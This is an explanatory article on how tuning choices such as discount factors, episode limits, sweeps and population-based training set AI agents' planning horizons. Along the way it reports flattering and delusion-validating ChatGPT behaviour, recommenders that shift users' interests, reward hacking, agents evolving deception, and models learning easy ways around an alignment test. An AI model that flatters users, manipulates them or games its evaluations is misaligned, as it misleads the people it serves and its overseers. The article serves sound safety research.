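# How Tuning Selects the Planning Horizons of AI Agents

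## What a planning horizon is and who chooses it

An AI agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it takes consequences into account when choosing what to do. A chess program that grabs a pawn and loses its queen three moves later has a shorter horizon than one that gives up a piece for an attack twenty moves away. In systems that learn by trial and error, the horizon depends heavily on a few numbers that developers set before or during training. Developers mostly choose these numbers by trying several values and keeping the ones that give the best scores, so an agent can end up with a long or short horizon without anyone deciding how far ahead it should look.

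Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action, then receives a new state and a numerical reward from the environment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return. In a language-model agent, which might write software or search the web through a series of tool calls, the language model is the policy.

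The discount factor, the episode length and the context length are the main settings that limit how far ahead an agent plans, and each limits something different.

### The discount factor

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step it lies in the future. With discounting, the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, however late it comes. In between, later rewards fade but never quite reach zero.

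Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or wait N steps for 10 points. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth 10γ^N, so an agent that maximizes its return waits only if 10γ^N > 1. It will wait up to 21 steps at γ = 0.9, up to 229 at 0.99, and up to 2,301 at 0.999. Raising γ by only 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the agent willing to wait about eleven times as long.

Because γ is hard to interpret, researchers usually convert it into an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, the distance over which discounted rewards still count for much. The formula is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. At γ = 0.99, earning one point per step forever gives the same return as earning one point per step for 100 steps without discounting. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) chose discount factors for their experiments so that the effective horizon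 roughly doubled each time, from 2 steps at γ = 0.5 to 512 steps at γ = 0.998.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Longest wait for 10 points over 1 now | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,301 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's choices. A reward exactly that far off keeps a little over a third of its weight, and the agent in the example waits about 2.3 effective horizons for a tenfold gain and would wait about 4.6 for a hundredfold one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition with an explicit tolerance, ε. It defines the effective horizon as the span that holds all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ,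 rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 230 steps, which nearly matches the 229 in the table because both calculations find when γ^N falls to one tenth.

A higher γ also doesn't always make an agent wait for a later reward, because the effect of γ depends on when the rewards and penalties come. Samiei and colleagues give a small example with two branches. The left branch gives 10 points at once. The right branch gives nothing, then 50 points, then takes 50 points away, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.2 the right branch is worth 8, so the agent goes left. At 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent goes right. At 0.8 the agent goes left again, because the later loss now counts nearly as much as the gain and the right branch is back to 8.

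According to *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020), researchers traditionally treated the discount factor γ as part of the problem, a statement of how much the future matters. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, tends to become unstable when the effective horizon is long, so researchers began to treat γ as a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer adjusts to make training work. *Reward Tweaking* notes that changing γ changes the problem the agent is solving and can leave it with a worse policy for the original task. The tension remains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where agents learned to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm while it ran. Larger discount factors reduced the agents' difficulty with planning far ahead but made their learning less stable.

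### Episodes, turns and context

An episode is one run of a task in training, such as a game of chess or an attempt to fix a bug. Rewards after the episode ends don't count toward it at all, whereas discounting only reduces the weight of later rewards. If an episode stops after 500 steps, an agent gains nothing in training by waiting for 10 points at step 501, even with no discounting (γ = 1). For language-model agents, the cap on episode length is often a turn limit, the largest number of actions or tool calls an agent may take in one episode.

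Whether a time limit removes later rewards depends on how the training code handles the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a standard open-source library of training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as winning or crashing. No more reward is available, so the learning algorithm sets the value of everything afterwards to zero. An episode is truncated when a time limit stops a task that could have continued. The algorithm can then use its own estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn, which researchers call bootstrapping.

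In one example, an agent learns to drive a racing car. If the end of the last lap counts as termination, the agent can take the final corner so fast that it would crash just past the finish line, because training ignores anything that would happen after the line. If it counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, a little slower and much more safely. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied the second treatment to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, by modifying it to keep bootstrapping (counting estimated future rewards) at time limits. It then scored two simulated walking robots over runs of up to a million steps. An episode limit therefore stops the agent from accounting for later rewards only where the code treats the limit as the end of the task.

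Context length is the amount of text, in tokens (words or pieces of words), that a language model can take into account at once. A short context removes the agent's memory of earlier events but does not change the weight of any future reward. For example, an agent on turn 300 may no longer have the instruction it received on turn 5 unless someone has arranged for notes or summaries.

Memory and foresight are easily confused because long projects need both. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) defined them separately. A policy's memory length is the number of recent observations its actions depend on. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action begins to show a higher total reward than its alternatives. If a task of T steps gives a reward only at the end, that length is T. They then built toy mazes in which they could increase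 each length separately. Agents with a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, handled tasks that required remembering an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but Transformers did not improve long-term credit assignment.

That result comes from small test problems and is weak evidence about the abilities of current language-model agents, but the distinction still applies to them. Doubling the context length lets an agent use more of its past, and may make longer episodes practical by leaving room for their records. However, later rewards still count toward earlier actions only if the discount factor and the episode limit allow it.

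### Four things people call a horizon

Much confusion on this subject comes from using "horizon" for four different things.

The training horizon is how far ahead a reward can lie and still influence the update to an earlier action. The discount factor and the episode limit jointly determine it. The evaluation horizon is the span over which the person or program doing the tuning scores performance. The reach of the agent's behaviour is how far ahead its actions in fact prepare for consequences. The reach of its goals, where it makes sense to credit an agent with goals, is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. An agent can behave far-sightedly without having a distant goal, for example by saving its work and leaving tidy notes out of habit.

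The training horizon can be short while any of the other three is long.

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the evaluation horizon as a fixed part of the problem and the planning horizon as an adjustable parameter of the algorithm. They scored every policy at γ = 0.99 but let the planner use any smaller value, and a smaller value sometimes produced a higher-scoring policy. An engineer who trains agents at γ = 0.9 and then compares their total scores over a whole game is also using different horizons for planning and evaluation, though probably without describing it that way.

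*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes training agents on immediate reward alone. It notes that an agent trained this way can still act sensibly over long stretches, just as language models learn to predict one token at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. An overseer can also add foresight through an approval reward, which is based on how useful the overseer expects an action to be and is given without waiting for the results.

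The argument is more speculative for goals. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or it might learn to want coins for all time. If both aims earn the same reward within the ten minutes, nothing that happens afterward can push training toward the first. Carlsmith cites humans as a precedent, since evolution has never selected for concern about the world a trillion years from now, yet some people have it. This shows that a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal about what happens after the training episode ends, is possible, but not how often one would arise.

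Developers sometimes want a model to pursue a long-term goal but can train it only on short episodes. For example, a company that wants a model to maximize next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes. Carlsmith suggests that it can instead reward the model today for actions that look likely to raise profit later. The model may then come to aim at long-term profit or at impressing its assessors, and which one is an open question.

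The word "episode" can also mislead. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, from the incentivized episode, the period over which training actually penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. If a training run lasts from January to July, its incentivized episode cannot be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything later. But it can be longer than the intuitive episode. Whether it is depends on how the training process works, including any selection on top of it.

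### Who does the choosing

That selection has two levels. The inner loop trains an agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network. The outer loop compares trained agents, or the settings that produced them, and keeps the better ones. The outer loop usually selects discount factors, turn limits and context lengths, and it takes several forms.

The oldest way to tune a planning horizon is for an engineer to adjust it by hand. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) write in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that a typical algorithm has a hand-picked discount factor that stays fixed throughout training.

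An engineer can run an automated sweep, in which a program trains agents with many combinations of settings from a list and reports which combination performed best, instead of guessing. In *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), where agents trace nerve fibres through brain scans, a sweep mostly selected discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, below the customary 0.9 to 0.99.

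Population-based training runs many agents side by side. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a version in which, at regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% of agents with copies of agents from the top 20%, then makes small random changes to every agent's settings. Because the outer loop copies weights as well as settings, it selects among learned behaviours directly, unlike an ordinary sweep over settings.

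In meta-gradient methods, the system learns the discount factor, γ. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues updates the agent using the current γ, evaluates the updated agent on new experience using a fixed reference γ, and then adjusts the current γ in the direction that would have improved that evaluation.

Curricula change the horizon on a schedule, usually starting short and lengthening it as the agent improves. *POMRL* (2022) notes that many deep reinforcement learning agents of the preceding years were trained with discount factors that rose gradually instead of staying fixed.

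All of these methods need a score, and every score is measured over some evaluation horizon. Even the meta-gradient method, which seems to remove the human choice, relies on a reference discount factor that a person picked. If tuning favors longer or shorter horizons, the period the score covers is the natural place to look for the cause.

### Three views of the selection

One view is that tuning pushes agents toward longer horizons, because the outer loop scores performance over longer spans than the inner loop does and keeps whatever scores well over them. The main laboratory evidence comes from Krueger and colleagues, who found that agents whose own updates ignored all future reward often learned to sacrifice reward now for reward later once population-based training was added. A rival view is that tuning selects the horizon that learning can support, because beyond some point the errors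 and instability from a longer horizon outweigh the benefit of foresight. Jiang and colleagues developed the theory behind this view. The third view is that developers should keep the training horizon short regardless of scores, because long-horizon training can teach an agent elaborate forms of reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues make this case for much stronger future systems and do not recommend the method for today's.

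The first two views can be partly reconciled. If scarce data and unreliable algorithms limit the horizon, that limit should rise as data and algorithms improve, and tuning would select longer horizons. So one question is what limits the horizon and whether that limit is temporary. Another is how strongly the outer loop selects when it consists of a few engineers comparing a few runs. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of such arguments on the forum LessWrong, counts ordinary hyperparameter tuning as an outer loop but leaves open whether it selects strongly enough to matter. Carlsmith expects it to be weak compared with the inner loop's training.

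The case for keeping the horizon short depends on other questions. One is whether training over longer spans changes only what agents can do or also what they aim at. The others are whether a short training horizon still constrains behaviour when an outer loop selects on long-run scores, and how much performance a developer gives up to find out.

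## The view that tuning selects for longer horizons

The argument for this view is that the inner and outer loops count different benefits. The inner loop adjusts a network's weights by gradient descent, which doesn't count benefits that arrive after the episode ends. An outer loop that compares agents after many episodes does count them, because they raise the agent's later scores. If an agent gives something up early and does better for it afterwards, the outer loop selects that agent, even though no one set out to select for foresight.

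*Non-myopia stories* makes the point with an imaginary AI that collects stamps. Its reward each day depends only on the stamps it collected that day. A hundred collectors train in parallel, and gradient descent updates their weights every 10 days. Every 50 days, an outer loop copies the weights of the 50 best collectors over those of the 50 worst. If one collector spends a day writing to dealers, it collects nothing that day but receives extra stamps for the next month. Gradient descent makes letter-writing a little less likely, because the reward for that day was zero. Over the 50 days, though, the letter-writer collects more stamps than its rivals, so the outer loop copies its weights.

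A type of collector that always finishes in the top half doubles its numbers in each round of copying. Starting from one in a hundred, it would take over the population in seven rounds, or 350 days. But gradient descent makes five updates between rounds, and each can weaken the collector's far-sighted behaviour. That behaviour will spread only if copying in the outer loop adds it faster than gradient descent in the inner loop removes it.

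One commenter on the post doubts that this process would produce an AI that aims to maximize stamps, because selection keeps behaviours that led to stamps in the past, and a collector could write letters out of habit without predicting the results. Another replies that an agent that can plan adapts to new circumstances before it has suffered from its mistakes, so selection would favour planners. The disagreement matters a great deal for what the agent's goals are, but less for how far ahead its behaviour reaches, since both kinds of collector give up stamps today and get more later.

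The post then extends the argument to engineers who tune settings by hand. It concedes that these engineers choose among far fewer agents, so their selection may be fairly weak and may not supply enough "bits of optimization" to make an agent far-sighted.

### The commercial argument

An outer loop favours far-sighted agents only if its score covers a long enough span. One reason to expect long spans is that customers want finished work, and finishing work usually takes longer than giving advice about it.

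The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A Tool AI, like a route planner, only supplies information for a person to act on, while an Agent AI takes the actions itself. Gwern argues that people mostly want the result and accept advice as a substitute, and that keeping a person in the process becomes a greater disadvantage as the machine improves. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. Law, custom and fear of disasters may slow the switch to agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to persist.

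Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which hyperparameters to train with, so tuning becomes one more task for a learning agent. An agent can also always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps and "a distant enough horizon to pay for the exploration". Exploration means giving up some reward at first, which a very short-sighted agent would never do. This part of the argument therefore assumes a long horizon and can't be used to show that tuning will produce one.

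Later writers repeat the commercial half of the argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the push toward agents to business sense and user demand. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on LessWrong, endorses Gwern's reasoning on the ground that agents "can actually do things". Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's reading list, argues instead that specialized tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

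Even if the commercial argument is right about agents, demand for them favors long horizons only where the valuable jobs take a long time, as much software work does. A trading program that buys and sells within microseconds is an agent by Gwern's definition, but its horizon may be tiny.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues tested the outer-loop argument in an environment simple enough to make far-sighted behaviour unmistakable. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting (betraying the other), whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their version, a single agent plays each round against its own previous move.

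| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the reward on the current step and takes a full point off the next one, so cooperating is better for any agent whose discount factor is above 0.5. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so an agent that follows its training should always defect. They counted cooperation as failing the test, because the designer had asked for a short-sighted agent.

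Each agent consisted of a single number that set its probability of defecting. The inner learner was REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. With REINFORCE alone, agents almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which also tuned the learning rate, the size of each update. The rewards and the discount factor stayed the same, but many agents now learned to cooperate.

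In tests with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, cooperation required a sufficiently large population and a short interval, meaning few training steps between rounds of copying. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual agent that cooperates a lot, and copying can then spread that behavior. Short intervals allow more rounds of copying and give the inner loop less time to train the copies to defect.

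A second test showed the same effect in supervised learning, where a system learns to make predictions and takes no actions in the usual sense. The task was to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable on the next step, and so easier to predict. Predictors given only ordinary training did not learn to use this effect. Adding population-based training often produced predictors that made larger immediate errors, which led to smaller errors later.

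### Longer time-scales and correlation

When the interval is longer than one step, the natural explanation for cooperation is that the outer loop works over a longer time-scale than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues also saw cooperation when the interval was a single step, which this can't explain. They proposed that the outer loop was also responding to a correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, and is benefiting from it. Ranking agents by current reward can therefore put cooperators ahead, even though each would have earned more on that step by defecting.

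They give an example in which five agents all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so the outer loop replaces a second agent with a copy of it. On the next step, the second agent defects for the first time and scores 1/2, but the original defector drops to −1/2 because of its previous defection. A defector therefore leads for only one step, then scores below the agents that kept cooperating, and the outer loop can replace it.

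Two control experiments isolated the mechanisms. In the first, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which adjusted the agent to maximize its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer time-scale is therefore enough to produce cooperation, even without copying agents.

The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with a discount factor of 0. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its last action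 mostly receives 0 for cooperating after it cooperated and −1/2 for defecting after it defected. Its estimate for cooperating is then at least as high as its estimate for defecting.

This failure occurred only when the researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and fixed the starting state as though it had just cooperated. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 runs failed, counting the first five, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour even without tuning, but it is no evidence that tuning lengthens horizons.

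The main result with population-based training is solid for the environment in which it was found, but that environment gave the outer loop an easy task. Each agent started with a random chance of defecting, centred on 50%, so about half the population leaned toward cooperation before any training, and the outer loop only had to preserve that tendency. In a large network, a tendency to invest across episodes might be common at the start of training or extremely rare, and this experiment doesn't show which.

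### The recommender, and a remedy that failed

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Here, changing the audience is the equivalent of an investment. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. It could improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

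The researchers compared 20 runs with population-based training against 20 matched runs without it. Each run had 20 recommenders, and population-based training copied the more accurate ones every 10 steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience.

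Some of this drift would have happened anyway, because audiences in the simulation drift whatever the recommender does. The evidence for selection is that the outer loop produced more drift than ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, but this was true only of recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it produced less. The pattern also held only when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. The effect could grow with capability if stronger learners are the ones that exploit such opportunities, but a network with one hidden layer is weak evidence for a prediction about large models.

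As a remedy, the researchers proposed context swapping. They trained several learners in parallel and moved each to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer raises the learner's own score and the outer loop doesn't favor it. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

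In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from settling into cooperation. In the recommender, swapping had no significant effect on the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. The researchers had expected swapping to cause problems there, because the audiences in the different copies grow apart and a recommender suited to one may be wrong for the next. The same problem would arise for an AI agent working with a particular customer or codebase, where swapping would also discard the knowledge that makes the agent useful.

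### From copying weights to choosing settings

Most developers run a sweep or try a few settings instead of using population-based training. This differs from the experiments in ways that weaken the argument.

Population-based training copies weights many times within one training run. In the recommender experiment, Krueger and colleagues didn't tune any settings, so all the selection came from copying weights. After a sweep, the developer often keeps only the best settings and trains a new agent from scratch with them. If an agent won because it happened to learn a far-sighted habit, that habit is lost with its weights unless the settings tend to produce it again. A developer who instead releases the winning agent does select weights, but only once.

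The amount of selection also differs. Researchers measure selection in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Choosing the best of 64 configurations supplies at most 6 bits, because halving 64 six times leaves one. Trying 1,024 configurations raises the limit only to 10 bits. If a far-sighted habit arises by chance in one training run out of 10,000, there is at most a 0.64% chance that any of 64 runs contains it. The 6 bits also have to cover everything else that affects the score, including the learning rate and luck.

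Population-based training can select much more strongly because selection accumulates over its rounds. When the top 20% replace the bottom 20%, a favoured type can roughly double its share, or about one bit of selection per round. A run of 1,000 steps with a round every 10 steps has 100 rounds. Agents keep changing between rounds, so each round can build on what earlier rounds kept.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws a similar contrast for tests of alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce aligned models, and the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models to pass the test, about 10% of those that pass should be aligned, according to the post, because models learn easy ways around the test.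 If the developer trains without the test and then uses it to discard the models that fail, 50% of the remaining models are aligned.

The same calculation applies to far-sighted agents. If one finished agent in ten invests across episodes, and such agents are nine times as likely to be selected, half of the selected agents will be far-sighted. Choosing among finished agents can make a tendency more common if training already produces it fairly often, but it cannot build up a rare one step by step. As the post acknowledges, real tuning falls somewhere between this kind of selection and a step-by-step process, because engineers use earlier results to decide what to try next.

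So a sweep is a weak way to find an unusual habit hidden in an agent's weights, but a good way to choose a discount factor, which takes very few bits to specify. Suppose an engineer tried discount factors of 0, 0.4 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and compared average reward over a long run. Agents that maximize their return would defect at the first two values and cooperate at the third, where they would earn half a point more per step. The engineer would therefore pick 0.9, lengthening the horizon by choosing among only three options.

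*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ordinary example of such tuning. The researchers compared discount factors of 0.995, 0.999 and 1 and kept 0.999, a choice that provides at most 1.6 bits of information. They usually changed one setting at a time and tested most candidates with a single random seed, using about two billion steps per run. Most changes made a modest difference. With so few comparisons and so much room for luck, this kind of tuning can set the training horizon directly but has little power to select for foresight beyond it.

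Investment across episodes also requires something to carry over from one episode to the next, such as the previous move in the prisoner's dilemma or the audience in the recommender. Many training environments reset completely, so nothing an agent does in one episode can raise its score in another. An outer loop cannot select for investment across episodes in these environments, though it can still favour longer horizons within an episode. The argument applies more readily to agents that keep notes, return to the same files or deal with the same users for months.

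### Outer loops around language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Krueger experiments on the weights of language models, or to have directly tested whether repeated retraining, or choosing among candidate releases, makes these models more far-sighted. The available evidence comes from related cases.

The best-documented outer loop at an AI company is the one that produced an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, combines the promising ones into one model, and evaluates the result. It then runs an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the April model's behaviour was slightly off, but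 OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the model three days later.

The A/B test apparently covered a much longer span than the training rewards, which rated individual responses. The argument for longer horizons requires this mismatch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the *New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version that won the test did well because users came back more often, and daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success.

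The model may have flattered users without learning to invest in future visits. OpenAI attributes the flattery partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier company statement, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. On this account, the inner loop produced the flattery by rewarding what pleased people immediately, and the outer loop kept it because pleased people came back. A short-sighted model can win a long-run comparison if its behaviour happens to raise the long-run score. There were also few rounds, since OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in about a year.

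Developers can train language models to act in one episode in ways that earn more reward in later ones. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model three attempts at each task and let it write notes to itself in between. Their method, LaMer, credits each attempt with part of the reward from later attempts, using a second discount factor that applies between episodes. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest overall of the ordinary reinforcement-learning methods they tested, on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site.

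| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than the ordinary method on the first attempt but much better by the third. Its training encourages agents to use early attempts to gather information. A developer choosing between the two methods for those tasks would therefore keep the ordinary one if the evaluation horizon were a single attempt and LaMer if it were three. But LaMer's training already gives early attempts credit for later rewards, so gradient descent could produce the foresight without selection by an outer loop. The best discount factor between episodes was 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 on Minesweeper,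 so the longest horizon was not always best.

More powerful automated outer loops for language-model agents already exist. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), one model proposes reward functions, other models train on them, and the proposer learns from those models' validation scores. Scores on validation and test problems rose together over the rounds, so the loop was finding real improvements. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system tests each new agent on a programming benchmark and adds it to an archive from which it builds later agents. Both systems run many more rounds of selection than an engineer with a short list of settings. However, they select reward functions and program code, and their reported scores measure task performance but don't measure foresight separately.

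When an outer loop selects among strategies, the result depends heavily on which strategies are available. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models wrote complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the more successful ones spread through a simulated population. Strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash led to aggressive populations in up to 77% of runs that started from a biased mix. Those from GPT-5.4 Mini led to cooperative populations in 70% of runs when the prompt asked the model to refine its work. Selection on payoffs from repeated play therefore doesn't reliably favour cooperation. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents evolved solely to win drifted toward deceptive strategies, which transferred well to unfamiliar settings. An outer loop can evidently spread behaviour that nobody requested, but deceiving an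 opponent to win the current game doesn't require a long horizon.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers the most recent theoretical support. It models selection on lineages, meaning populations of copies of the same agent. In its example, the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does that, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, so it has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although a copy that chooses at random in those proportions succeeds only 68% of the time.

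As with the cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, selection here favours behaviour that puts an individual copy at a disadvantage but benefits its successors. The mechanism differs because the lineage survives by diversifying against a risk that all copies share, and no copy needs to look ahead. Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small neural networks. They have proposed an experiment on language models but have not yet run it.

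## The view that tuning settles on the horizon the data can support

Looking further ahead often doesn't improve an agent's score over a long evaluation, although the argument for longer horizons assumes it will. Looking ahead means relying on predictions, and an agent with poor predictions can do better by ignoring the distant future than by planning for events that won't happen. On this view, a developer who compares horizons will often keep one shorter than the task's, even when the evaluation horizon is long.

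### Planning with an inaccurate model

Jiang and colleagues worked out the theory for an agent that plans using a model estimated from data. Suppose the agent can be in any of 10 states and has 2 actions in each. It tries each of the 20 state-action pairs n times and records where it ends up. If an action led from state 3 to state 7 in four tries out of ten, the model gives that transition a probability of 40%. The agent then computes the best policy for the model, as though the model were exact, and follows it in the real environment.

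The evaluation discount, γ_eval, determines the score, and the planning discount, γ, can be any value up to γ_eval. The planning loss is how far the agent's policy scores below the best possible policy in the real environment, measured from the starting state where the shortfall is largest.

With an exact model, the only reason to plan with a γ below γ_eval is to save computation. With an estimated model, the planner can also overfit by picking a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data. The risk grows with the number of policies it chooses from. Similarly, someone who tries a thousand betting systems on last year's races will probably find one that would have made money by chance.

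Theorem 1 shows that γ controls this number, which is the count of policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one such policy (assuming no ties), because transition probabilities don't affect the choices of an agent that counts only the next reward. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set and eventually adds many. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and the number that could be optimal grows from 1 to at least 256.

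Jiang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in some environment at one γ is also optimal in some environment at any higher γ. Their proof works by slowing the environment down. Suppose a policy is optimal in one environment at γ = 0.5, and a second environment is the same except that the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step. Each move then takes nine times as long on average, and an agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies in the second environment exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the first. The policy is therefore optimal in the second environment at γ = 0.9.

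The proof that the set becomes large uses one state that gives the highest reward forever and another that gives less forever. For almost any policy, there is an environment in which the policy's actions lead to the better state and all other actions lead to the worse one. A sufficiently patient agent in that environment would follow the policy, even if it had to give up small rewards on the way.

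Theorem 2 uses this count to limit the planning loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

R_max(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n)

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies from Theorem 1. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, which reaches zero when γ = γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases.

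The trade-off is easier to see in effective horizons. If H and H_eval are the effective horizons for γ and γ_eval, then in units of R_max the first term is H_eval − H and the second is 2H² times the square root. Increasing H by one step reduces the first term by one, while the second term grows at least as fast as H².

The table shows this calculation for the problem with 10 states and 2 actions, with γ_eval = 0.99, δ = 0.05 and all 1,024 policies counted. Losses are in units of R_max. A policy can earn at most 100 units in total, so it can lose at most 100, and any bound above 100 is uninformative.

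| Samples per state-action pair | Bound when planning at γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon with the lowest bound, in steps | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,650 | 3 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 522 | 10 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 30 | 85 |
| 1,000,000 | 52 | 96 | 52 |

At γ = 0.99, the bound drops below 100 only with about 270,000 samples per state-action pair, or more than five million samples for a problem with ten states. No practical planner needs so much data, so a developer can't use the theorem to choose γ. The theorem does support using a longer horizon when there is more data. In this calculation, the horizon with the lowest bound grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times longer.

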